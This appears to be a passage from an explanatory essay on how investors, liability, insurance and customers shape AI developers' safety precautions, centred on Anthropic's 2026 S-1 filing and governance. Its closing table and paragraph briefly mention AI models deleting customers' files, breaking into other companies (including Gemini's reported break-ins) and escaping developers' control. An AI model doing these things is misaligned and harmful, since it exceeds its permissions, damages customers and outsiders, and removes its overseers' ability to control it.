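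Anthropic told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Falling behind would be expensive, since more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

Vercel's platform passes software developers' requests to different AI models. Openly published models processed over half of all text there in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, though Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money spent. The shift to open models probably has more to do with price than with safeguards, but it moves work to models that their developers can't monitor or cut off. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, has asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails as open Chinese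 models gain ground.

A serious incident at any frontier developer could also damage the reputation of the whole industry, Anthropic warned in passages quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Careful companies would then suffer part of the damage from a careless one's mistake, and the careless one would escape part of it. This would weaken the reward for being careful alone, as in the race models, where each company counts only its own share of a common danger. It would also give careful companies a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

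### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors might seem better placed than customers to discipline a developer, because they study it closely and have more money at stake. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public see what investors are told. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file an S-1, which sets out its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and spent 93 of the 335 pages on risks.

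Anthropic conceded in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also said that it regularly has to make judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it ought to restrict. Anthropic's precautions might not be enough if other AI companies don't adopt similar ones, which they may not.

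Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon could cause it "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court. It also lists as reputational risks that people may disagree with its positions on political and social issues, or with its failure to take a position. A company that can lose customers either way gets no clear commercial signal about whether to take a stand.

All of these warnings concern damage to the business, because that is what the law requires a company to disclose. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second prospectus. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so even perfectly informed investors would undervalue precautions against a disaster that cost the world more than the company was worth.

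### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company explains that this status requires it to balance three things:

- the financial interests of its shareholders
- the best interests of people materially affected by what it does
- its stated public benefit, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

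The second and third of these cover people who never buy anything from Anthropic and so have no say as customers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Elon Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have been required to weigh other considerations too.

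But a duty to balance interests doesn't require directors to put the public's interest first. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The company doesn't have to reach any particular level of safety, and it tells investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The status mostly gives directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit if they want to.

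Whether Anthropic's directors want to restrain the company depends on who chooses them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic from valuing speed above everything else. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company's success, and they elect three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who may cast the deciding vote, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. Gadinis notes that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

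Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to be either more careful or less careful. If they dislike its decisions, they can only sell their shares. That puts little immediate pressure on a company that, by Mowshowitz's count, had $131 billion on hand before the listing. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need investors' goodwill again.

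There is little evidence yet of how investors react when a developer makes a sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to the next model's training, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He had also said that the company was holding back the general release of new frontier models, and had called the delays costly. The rise is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. But it covers a single day, eleven days after the shares began trading, and the figure isn't adjusted for the wider market's movement. Investors may also have been reacting to something else.

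### How some of the costs come home

The case against market discipline can be overstated. Accidents become public, victims sue, insurers charge for risk, and large customers question developers closely. Each of these can cost a developer money when it harms other people.

Partial liability can be enough to change a developer's decision. In the example of the month's delay, customers' money covered $500 million of the $1 billion cost. If courts would make the developer pay for one-ninth of the $4.5 billion of expected harm to outsiders, that would cover the other $500 million, and the developer would break even by waiting.

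This works only while the developer can afford the damages. Suppose the $5 billion of expected harm came from a 1-in-200 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and that the developer would go bankrupt after paying out $50 billion. Avoiding the disaster would then save it only $250 million in expected damages, however strict the law was. Even with the customers' $500 million added, the total would be less than the cost of the delay.

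Insurance can make developers pay for the risk of a rare accident before it happens, through regular premiums. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, an insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to cover it. A developer that halved the risk, and could prove it, might save $50 million a year. But an insurer has to be able to pay the claim. Anthropic warned in its filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If nobody will insure the worst risks, developers that neglect them won't pay higher premiums as a result.

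The largest business customers could insist on safety terms in their contracts, and two of them supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic told investors that people who like Claude at home get their employers to adopt it, so a consumer boycott could eventually lose it business contracts as well as subscriptions. But large buyers will mostly ask for protection against harm to themselves, and have little reason to pay for tests that protect other people.

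The table sorts some typical harms by how much of this pressure is likely to reach the developer.

| Harm | Who suffers | Likely pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant deletes a customer's files | The customer | Strong: the customer notices at once and can leave or claim compensation |
| A business customer's data leaks | The customer and its own clients | Strong, once someone discovers the leak |
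| A model under test breaks into another company | A known outsider | Moderate: the victim can sue and publicise it, if it finds out |
| Criminals use a model to attack many small organisations | Scattered outsiders | Weak: victims may never learn which model the attackers used |
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | Possibly millions of people | Very weak: the damage exceeds what the developer or its insurers can pay |
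| A developer loses control of an internal model | Possibly everyone | Very weak: customers have nothing to refuse to buy, and the damage may be irreversible |

If developers disclosed incidents promptly, they would face more pressure over break-ins and misuse. Customers, insurers and courts could have acted on Gemini's three break-ins in May if they had known about them then. Disclosure after the fact does much less about a biological attack or a model that has escaped control. For those risks, someone has to be able to check the precautions and insist on better ones before anything goes wrong.
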